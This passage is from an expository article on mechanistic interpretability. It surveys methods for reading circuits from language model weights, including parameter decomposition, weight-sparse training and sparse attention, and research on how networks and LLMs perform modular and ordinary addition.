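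This is a particular problem for circuits, because a prompt may depend on a neuron's offshoot rather than its main job. A complete catalogue of main jobs would save researchers a lot of time labelling circuits, but they would still need to check each neuron's role on the prompts they want to explain. Cammarata calls his audit preliminary and promises a technical companion paper, which had not appeared when the first reports came out.

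### Models that put activations into words

Arora and colleagues contrast their pipeline with the more direct approach of training a language model to turn another model's internal activations into ordinary language. Their examples are predictive concept decoders (2025) and activation oracles (2026). Such a system doesn't need anyone to choose between neurons and features, draw a graph or group its nodes.

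Given the activations at the end of the Dallas question, the system might write "the model is thinking of Texas". Unlike a labelled circuit, that sentence wouldn't identify the components that computed the state or show whether later layers used it. The system might also have used its own geographic knowledge to infer Texas from traces of "Dallas" in the activations. ADAG and the other pipelines also rely on language models with this knowledge, but each of their labels belongs to a specific set of neurons or features, so a researcher can change those activations and test whether the answer changes as the label suggests.

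## Can the explanation be read from the weights?

Researchers usually label neurons and features using texts they have run through the model, but a component may behave differently on a text nobody tried. The weights are the same for every text. Together with the model's nonlinear functions, they determine what the model can do on any input, so researchers would like to read explanations directly from them.

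### Connections that do not depend on the input

In an attribution graph, the weight between two features changes from prompt to prompt because it includes the frozen attention patterns. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, start from a simpler quantity. They take two transcoder features at the same token position and consider only the direct path through the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, the influence is

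$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the vector it writes and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The dot product is fixed once the transcoders have been trained, so a researcher can calculate it for every pair of features without running the model.

Many of the largest dot products have no effect in practice, because superposition often makes the directions of unrelated features overlap. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.5, and its connections are 0.5 from "Texas" and 0.6 from "sonnet". "Texas" reaches an activation of 4, so it contributes 2.0 and switches the feature on. "Sonnet" has the larger connection, but its activation never goes above 2, so it contributes at most 1.2. No other feature active in texts about poetry supplies the remaining 0.3, so "say Austin" stays off.

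Ameisen and colleagues had tried to correct for this interference by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together. The corrected values often differed greatly from the originals. They also depend on the texts used to count how often features are active together, and reading the weights was supposed to avoid this dependence on particular texts.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-2B. A feature in layer 20 responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A feature in layer 18 also connects to it very strongly, and that feature's own strongest tokens include "all", "All" and "ALL". The connection between the two features is real, since it also appears in an attribution graph for "The team completed all".

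### Describing features with WeightLens and CircuitLens

WeightLens, the first of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, uses such connections to describe features without a language model or a collection of texts. It works through the layers from first to last:

1. It calculates how strongly each token's embedding connects to the feature and keeps only extreme outliers, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model.
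2. It finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the list.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards any token that does not activate the feature.

The third step removes much of the interference, but it can also remove real connections. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to code that draws plots. WeightLens found a strong connection to it from an earlier feature for words like "plotted", but dropped these words because they did not activate the layer-3 feature on their own. It kept "receptor", which activates the feature but is only part of what it responds to.

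Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions on four measures, using a language model as the judge. Clarity is high if texts written from the description activate the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on ordinary texts that fit the description than on other texts, and purity is high if the feature is active on few other texts. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the described concept more or less common in the model's output.

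In tests on about 250 features per layer, WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher for clarity and responsiveness than descriptions based on activations, but lower for purity. WeightLens often finds a token that activates a feature but misses the contexts in which other tokens activate it. Faithfulness was low for every method, perhaps because changing a single transcoder feature rarely has much effect on the output.

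WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Weights alone work best for features that respond to particular tokens. These features are common in early layers but, in Gemma and Llama, much rarer in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. Descriptions based on activations also tended to be poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe.

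CircuitLens is designed for features that depend on context, and it needs texts. For each text that activates a feature, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head, then masks the tokens that contributed little. It groups the texts by the heads and earlier features responsible for the activation, and a language model describes each group and then combines the descriptions. CircuitLens can also mark which generated tokens the feature promoted. One feature in layer 21 was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, which suggested no clear role, but it mainly promoted phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

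CircuitLens's descriptions from 24 million tokens of text were competitive with, and sometimes better than, activation-based descriptions from 2.3 billion tokens, though CircuitLens did best with the larger dataset. Both methods describe transcoder features, so some of the weights they use belong to the transcoder rather than the model.

### Splitting the model's own weights

Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire avoid transcoders by dividing the model's own weight matrices into simple parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a small remainder:

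$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For an input $x$, subcomponent $c$ computes the dot product $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A matrix can be split up like this in endless ways. Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents with four aims:

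- They should add up to the original weights, so training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.
- The model should need as few of them as possible on any one input.
- The model's output should stay the same when any combination of the unneeded ones is removed, wholly or partly.
- Each one should be simple. The rank-one form helps with this, and a penalty on subcomponents that are needed too often discourages one part from doing several jobs.

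An auxiliary network gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token, to indicate whether the input needs it. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a subcomponent has to stay at full strength if $g_c$ is 1 but can be kept, weakened or removed if $g_c$ is 0. Some masks are random, and others are adversarial, meaning that an optimisation procedure searches for the permitted mask that changes the model's output the most.

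Removing all the seemingly unneeded parts together isn't enough to show that they are unimportant. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant. But an adversarial mask removes only A, which lowers the logit by 5, so training has to assign both A and B high importance.

Adversarial ablation also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could contain a separate set of weights for each training prompt, with each set marked as important only on that prompt. It would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the model works. An adversarial mask would switch on the sets for other prompts and ruin the output.

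### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

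They measured how well the decomposed model predicted text without the remainder, then compared its loss with the original model's loss during training. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text as well as the decomposed model.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
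| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The subcomponents together are close to the original model, but the few hundred selected for each input leave out a good deal. Adversarial masks had a much larger effect. The KL divergence between the original and masked outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst mask and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition can be made more robust, but they don't aim for complete robustness because an adversary can add up small amounts of interference that would never matter in normal use.

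VPD predicted text better than transcoders when each method replaced all four MLP layers with the same number of active parts. This comparison favoured VPD because the researchers had trained it to match the model's final output, but had trained the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained and tested both methods on the same objectives, VPD had no general advantage, though its results depended less on the objective. Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as the standard transcoders' features when the researchers ignored subcomponents with an importance below 0.1.

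When given more features, transcoders used nearly all of them, splitting broad features into narrower ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half the original capacity or four times as much. This stable count is some evidence that the number of subcomponents VPD finds reflects the model rather than the researchers' choice of dictionary size.

### One behaviour across several heads

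A subcomponent of an attention matrix can span all the heads in a layer. For head $h$, the score between a query vector $x_q$ and a key vector $x_k$ is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$s^h = \sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_q)\,\big(u_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_{K,c'}^h\big)\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_k)$$

The matrix $R_\tau$ represents the rotary position embedding for two tokens at distance $\tau$. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so researchers can plot how strongly each pair favours nearby or distant tokens before looking at any text. Kamath and colleagues left this effect of position out of their QK attributions.

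Several heads in layer 1 of the small model attend to recent tokens. One of them puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, so it looks like an ordinary previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the pattern across these heads to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each necessary on more than 96 per cent of tokens. The pair's interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect.

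So the model has one mechanism for looking at recent tokens, and several heads implement it. The heads seem to copy different information from those tokens, which would let the layer move more information than a single head could, but the evidence for this is weak.

### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents needed for this prediction and used gradients to estimate each one's influence on the next. Adversarial pruning left 150 subcomponents, with two main pathways among them.

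The first begins at "princess". Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the word, and the second is also active on women's names. In the last attention layer, a value subcomponent picks up this signal. The query and key subcomponents there are active on almost every token, so the model moves the signal to "lost" only because "princess" is the previous token. An output subcomponent then raises the logit of "her". Ablating this output subcomponent in the full model changes the top answer to "his".

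The second pathway begins at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to verbs and activate two subcomponents in the third MLP layer that promote pronouns. This pathway therefore makes a pronoun likely, while the first pathway supplies the gender.

The researchers then pruned the graph again without adversarial masks. Only six subcomponents remained, and they matched the main steps of the two pathways almost exactly. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original model's 0.586. An adversarial mask that could restore any of the other subcomponents reduced it to less than 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but not to suppress the pathways that lead to other words. Even the larger graph was incomplete, since an adversarial mask lowered its probability for "her" to 0.443.

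For "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared at the same positions. The six-part graph for "his" contained a pathway less specific to gender, and running only those six parts on the princess prompt produced "his". Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the model may predict a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. The ablation result for "her" fits this inference, but both tests use nearly identical sentences.

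They suspect that much earlier circuit discovery has the same problem as the six-part graph, because it also relied on masks without an adversary. The pronoun graph supports that suspicion for their own subcomponents, but it doesn't show whether an adversary would damage a circuit of heads or transcoder features as badly.

### Editing a weight by hand

If a subcomponent's description is correct, changing what the subcomponent writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of them with the unembedding direction of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

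They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten, it had fewer side effects on the nearby text but did worse on text in general. The researchers had picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result shows that a precise edit is possible, not that most behaviours can be edited this way. A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, got better fine-tuning results by training only the one subcomponent described as exclusively about German.

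### Tying weights to activation features

VPD learns partly from changes in the model's final output, which are an indirect signal for a matrix many layers earlier. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposes ASPD, a method that learns from each matrix's own output. ASPD also splits a matrix into rank-one components, but it pairs each component with a feature of the residual stream, and the component is on exactly when that feature is active. Training requires the components to reproduce the matrix's output and the features to reproduce the activations.

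To find connections between matrices, Cao and colleagues calculate

$$\text{Interact}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[g_{c_2} e_{c_1}\right]\,(u_{c_1}\cdot v_{c_2})$$

The dot product compares what the first component writes with what the second reads. The average measures how strongly the first contributes ($e_{c_1}$) when the second is on ($g_{c_2} = 1$). Two components that are never active together therefore score zero even if their overlap is large, but the score again depends on a sample of text.

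They applied ASPD to the name task that Wang and colleagues had explained in terms of whole attention heads. Without being given the known circuit, ASPD found components for detecting duplicates, induction, S-inhibition and moving names. For example, a duplicate-name component in L3H0 and an induction component in L5H5 both feed an S-inhibition component in L8H6. This is more detailed than the original diagram because it identifies which part of each head's weights performs the function. But the researchers knew what to look for, so the result tests the method more than it adds to knowledge of the task.

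Cao and colleagues also compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. A language model saw four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time with ASPD and 20 per cent with VPD, which is no better than chance. VPD improved when they added their local training signal but still did worse than ASPD.

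This test measures whether a component responds to a coherent set of texts, not whether the other components can be removed in any combination, which is VPD's main aim. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's ablation objectives to ASPD, found that they had mixed or negative effects, and left them out.

### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced the vast majority of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the model separately for each of several simple tasks, leaving a circuit for each one. Each node in a circuit is a single row or column of a weight matrix, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head.

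One circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the logit of the matching mark. The circuit has so few connections that a researcher can follow the whole calculation without first grouping or labelling hundreds of features.

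Gao and colleagues found that these models learned simpler circuits for the tasks than dense models did. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' ability to predict text, though larger models offered a better trade-off. Each model has to be trained from scratch. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

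A circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested each surviving weight with an automated procedure, because even a sparse model has tens of thousands of them. It reports that a substantial fraction can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

Sparse weights make a circuit easier to read, but pruning can still produce a circuit that isn't the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, replicated the main results on new tasks but found that parts of a pruned circuit can function differently than they did in the full model. Some pruned circuits also behaved very differently from the model on inputs slightly unlike those used for pruning.

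### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They leave the weights dense and reduce the number of tokens each head attends to. Each possible link between two tokens has a gate, and the query and key determine the probability that it is open. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas an ordinary softmax gives every available token some attention.

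Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. For GPT-2, the original loss was 3.48, the limit was 3.50, and only 0.22 per cent of the links stayed open, far fewer than one per token in each head. For OLMo-7B, the original loss was 2.25, the limit was 2.29, and 0.44 per cent of the links stayed open.

Draye and colleagues then used activation patching to find circuits that accounted for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. These circuits had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than circuits in the original models. Attribution graphs were also simpler, because fewer heads could have carried the information along each edge.

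The fine-tuned model performs about as well as the original, but it may not work the same way. When toy models were trained to add two-digit numbers, the original spread information about each digit over all the positions, while the sparse version used a few clear links. An explanation of the sparse version would describe the original poorly. The method also leaves the MLP layers dense, so researchers would still need neurons, transcoders or weight components to explain them.

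### From small models to large ones

Bushnaq and colleagues tested parameter decomposition on a four-layer model, where they traced only a few behaviours. In May 2026, they described the method as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Cao and colleagues worked on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, but their comparison there used only one matrix from one attention layer. Good scores on separate matrices don't show that errors would stay small if someone replaced all of a large model's matrices at once, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with their small model.

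A larger decomposition would also leave the nonlinear functions unexplained, because several subcomponents can feed the same neuron and interact there. Bushnaq and colleagues found preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but have not yet turned them into a set of operations that would reproduce the model's output.

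## When does a circuit description amount to an algorithm?

A circuit for adding 36 and 59 might contain neurons labelled "36", "59" and "say 95". These labels identify the parts, but nobody could use them to work out what the model will answer to 47 + 28. An algorithm gives every step from any valid input to the output, so researchers can use it to predict what the model will do with inputs they haven't tried, including which ones it will get wrong. They have come closest to this standard with small networks that do only one kind of sum.

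### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value $P$, as on a clock. With $P = 12$, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with $P = 113$, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised the training answers, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could add the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

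By analysing the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues found a procedure with three steps:

1. The embedding matrix places each number on several circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to $P-1$ go round the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, using the identities
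$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$
3. The output weights compare the result with each possible answer $c$ and add up the comparisons over all the circles:
$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The constants $\alpha_k$ set the strength of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, so the logit peaks there.

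On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour spans 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which is the position of 2 on the clock. The table shows the third step for some possible answers, with two frequencies of equal strength.

| Answer $c$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | Sum |
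|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.13 with the first frequency alone, but it leads every other answer by at least 1 with both frequencies. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

The formula for the logits explained 95 per cent of their variance over all pairs and answers. When the researchers replaced the model's logits with the formula's, the loss on the test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula leaves out was slightly harmful to the task. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple polynomials in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while keeping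 only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

The algorithm also helped explain the delay in training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the model did with only the five frequencies. The circular method developed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes through the data, before the model suddenly improved on new sums. The test scores alone had not shown this gradual development.

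### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with $P = 59$. One of them, a transformer with ordinary attention, used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally, solved the task by a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

The Clock has to multiply a cosine that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and attention provides a way to multiply. The Pizza instead takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

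$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of this midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, or the exact opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ordinary MLP neurons can compute absolute values easily. The resulting logits are

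$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

for each circle. The Clock's formula lacks the first factor, which makes the Pizza less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, these four sums all have the answer 2, but the Pizza gives that answer different logits:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
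| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. The Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

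Because the two formulas make different predictions, Zhong and colleagues could compare them. On single circles from the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. So a formula can explain three quarters of this variance and still describe the wrong algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. As attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Many used neither in a clear form, since only 34 per cent of one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for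 future work.

The Clock and the Pizza have much in common, and whether they count as two algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm for the task. A description that abstract would apply to more networks but would have to omit differences such as the Pizza's trouble with 10 + 4.

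### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Researchers can rarely write a formula for all the logits of a large language model, but they often have a proposed algorithm with a few intermediate steps and want to know whether the model carries out those steps. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It describes the algorithm as variables connected by rules and maps each variable to some part of the network's internal state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing that part of the state always has the same effect as changing the variable.

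Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a model implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first calculates $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher takes two sums, 2 + 3 + 4 and 5 + 1 + 7. In the algorithm, replacing the first sum's $S$ with the second's changes it from 5 to 6, so the answer becomes 6 + 4 = 10. The researcher then runs the model on 2 + 3 + 4, but replaces the part of its state thought to hold $S$ with the same part from its run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the hypothesis is right, the model should also answer 10, which is not the correct answer to either sum.

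An interchange intervention is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a swap between two inputs as successful if the network and the algorithm then gave the same result. The proportion of successful swaps is called interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which looked for causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca, a high score justifies the claim that the algorithm is a faithful interpretation. But *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which swaps to test, so a score applies only to the kinds of swaps the researchers chose.

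Early work looked for each variable in a particular set of neurons. This required a slow search through possible sets and could fail if the network spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where the variable is. DAS rotates the network's state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates the result back:

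$$h' = R^\top\big(M R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - M) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the states on the two inputs, $R$ is the rotation, and $M$ selects the coordinates to swap. Training adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose two neurons have the values (3, 1) on one input and (5, 5) on another, and the network uses only their sum, which is 4 for the first input and 10 for the second. Replacing the first neuron's value on the first input with its value on the second gives (5, 1), whose sum of 6 matches neither input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn a rotation whose first coordinate is proportional to the sum and whose second is proportional to the difference. Replacing only the first coordinate then gives (6,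 4), which has the second input's sum of 10 and keeps the first input's difference of 2. In the tests that introduced DAS, it did at least as well as a search through sets of neurons, and it found one mapping with 100 per cent accuracy.

### When the mapping does the computation

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes meaningless without some such restriction. If the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons,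 in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

A sufficiently complicated mapping can achieve perfect accuracy by carrying out the algorithm itself. If a layer's state still contains the whole input, the mapping can extract the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Wang and colleagues' name task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Their non-linear mapping, a reversible neural network, reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that fail at the task. These results go beyond the theorem,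 which assumes that the network solves the task.

A simpler task asks whether the vectors are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. Researchers using DAS with linear mappings had found that the intermediate variables were much harder to locate in the last of three layers. With non-linear mappings, this pattern disappeared and the variables were easy to locate in every layer. However, one algorithm, which copies the first vector and then calculates the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50 per cent with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear mapping was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but researchers may not be able to train one.

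One response is to require the mapping to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. Such a test exposes a mapping that has only memorised how to produce the right outputs. But the test has to be strict, because the same mappings did generalise to new prompts with familiar names.

Another response is to allow only linear mappings. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the name task, whereas the most complex non-linear mapping was near 100 per cent accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to prefer the linear result but say they cannot justify this formally. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have supplied part of the solution too.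 Linearity also does not guarantee a unique answer, since several algorithms can align with one network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some empirical support for linear mappings. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This evidence is limited because most researchers have searched with linear mappings, which would miss non-linear representations. The circles in modular addition are compatible with linear mappings because each circle, though curved, lies in a flat plane that a rotation can isolate.

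### A bag of heuristics

Language models also learn ordinary addition, and researchers have described their method in three different ways. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. When the researchers mean-ablated everything else, this circuit kept 96 per cent of the right answer's logit, on a scale where ablating the whole model gives zero. Good performance required only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of those MLP layers.

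Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. The researchers wrote a program that assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covered. The program found at least one rule for 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

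They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly raises the logits of many answers and the right answer gains the most in total. For 226 − 68, one rule might promote numbers from 150 to 180 and another might promote numbers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 would gain from both, and other rules would have to separate them.

Ablation supported the rules. Turning off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. On any given prompt, turning off neurons whose rules applied reduced accuracy far more than turning off the same number whose rules did not. A researcher can therefore use the rules to predict which neurons matter for a new sum.

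The model's mistakes are harder to predict from the rules. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that it might fail when too few rules applied. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. The size of that effect depends on their exact activations and weights, so the list of rules is an incomplete algorithm. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves after looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model.

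### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models were 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent accurate. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's state after its first layer showed that its representation of numbers repeats with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also changes steadily as the numbers grow. They modelled this as

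$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this version has four circles. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 36 and 56 are at the same point because they share a last digit. The circle with period 100 and the line keep them apart.

The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by changing the first number in a sum and then patching in a state for the original number. The true state raised the original answer's logit by up to 8.34. A state calculated from the helix's nine terms raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the true states and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the standard summary on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so models probably also represent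 numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a + b$, and later MLP layers turn this into the answer. About 1 per cent of the model's neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

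However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, though they suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities. The Clock and the Pizza differ in this step, and either could produce a helix for $a + b$, so the experiments support addition on circles more strongly than they support the Clock in particular. The researchers also say that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines. The helix for $a + b$ had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. Models that split numbers into single digits, as Gemma-2-9B does, must need additional steps.

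### Do the accounts conflict?

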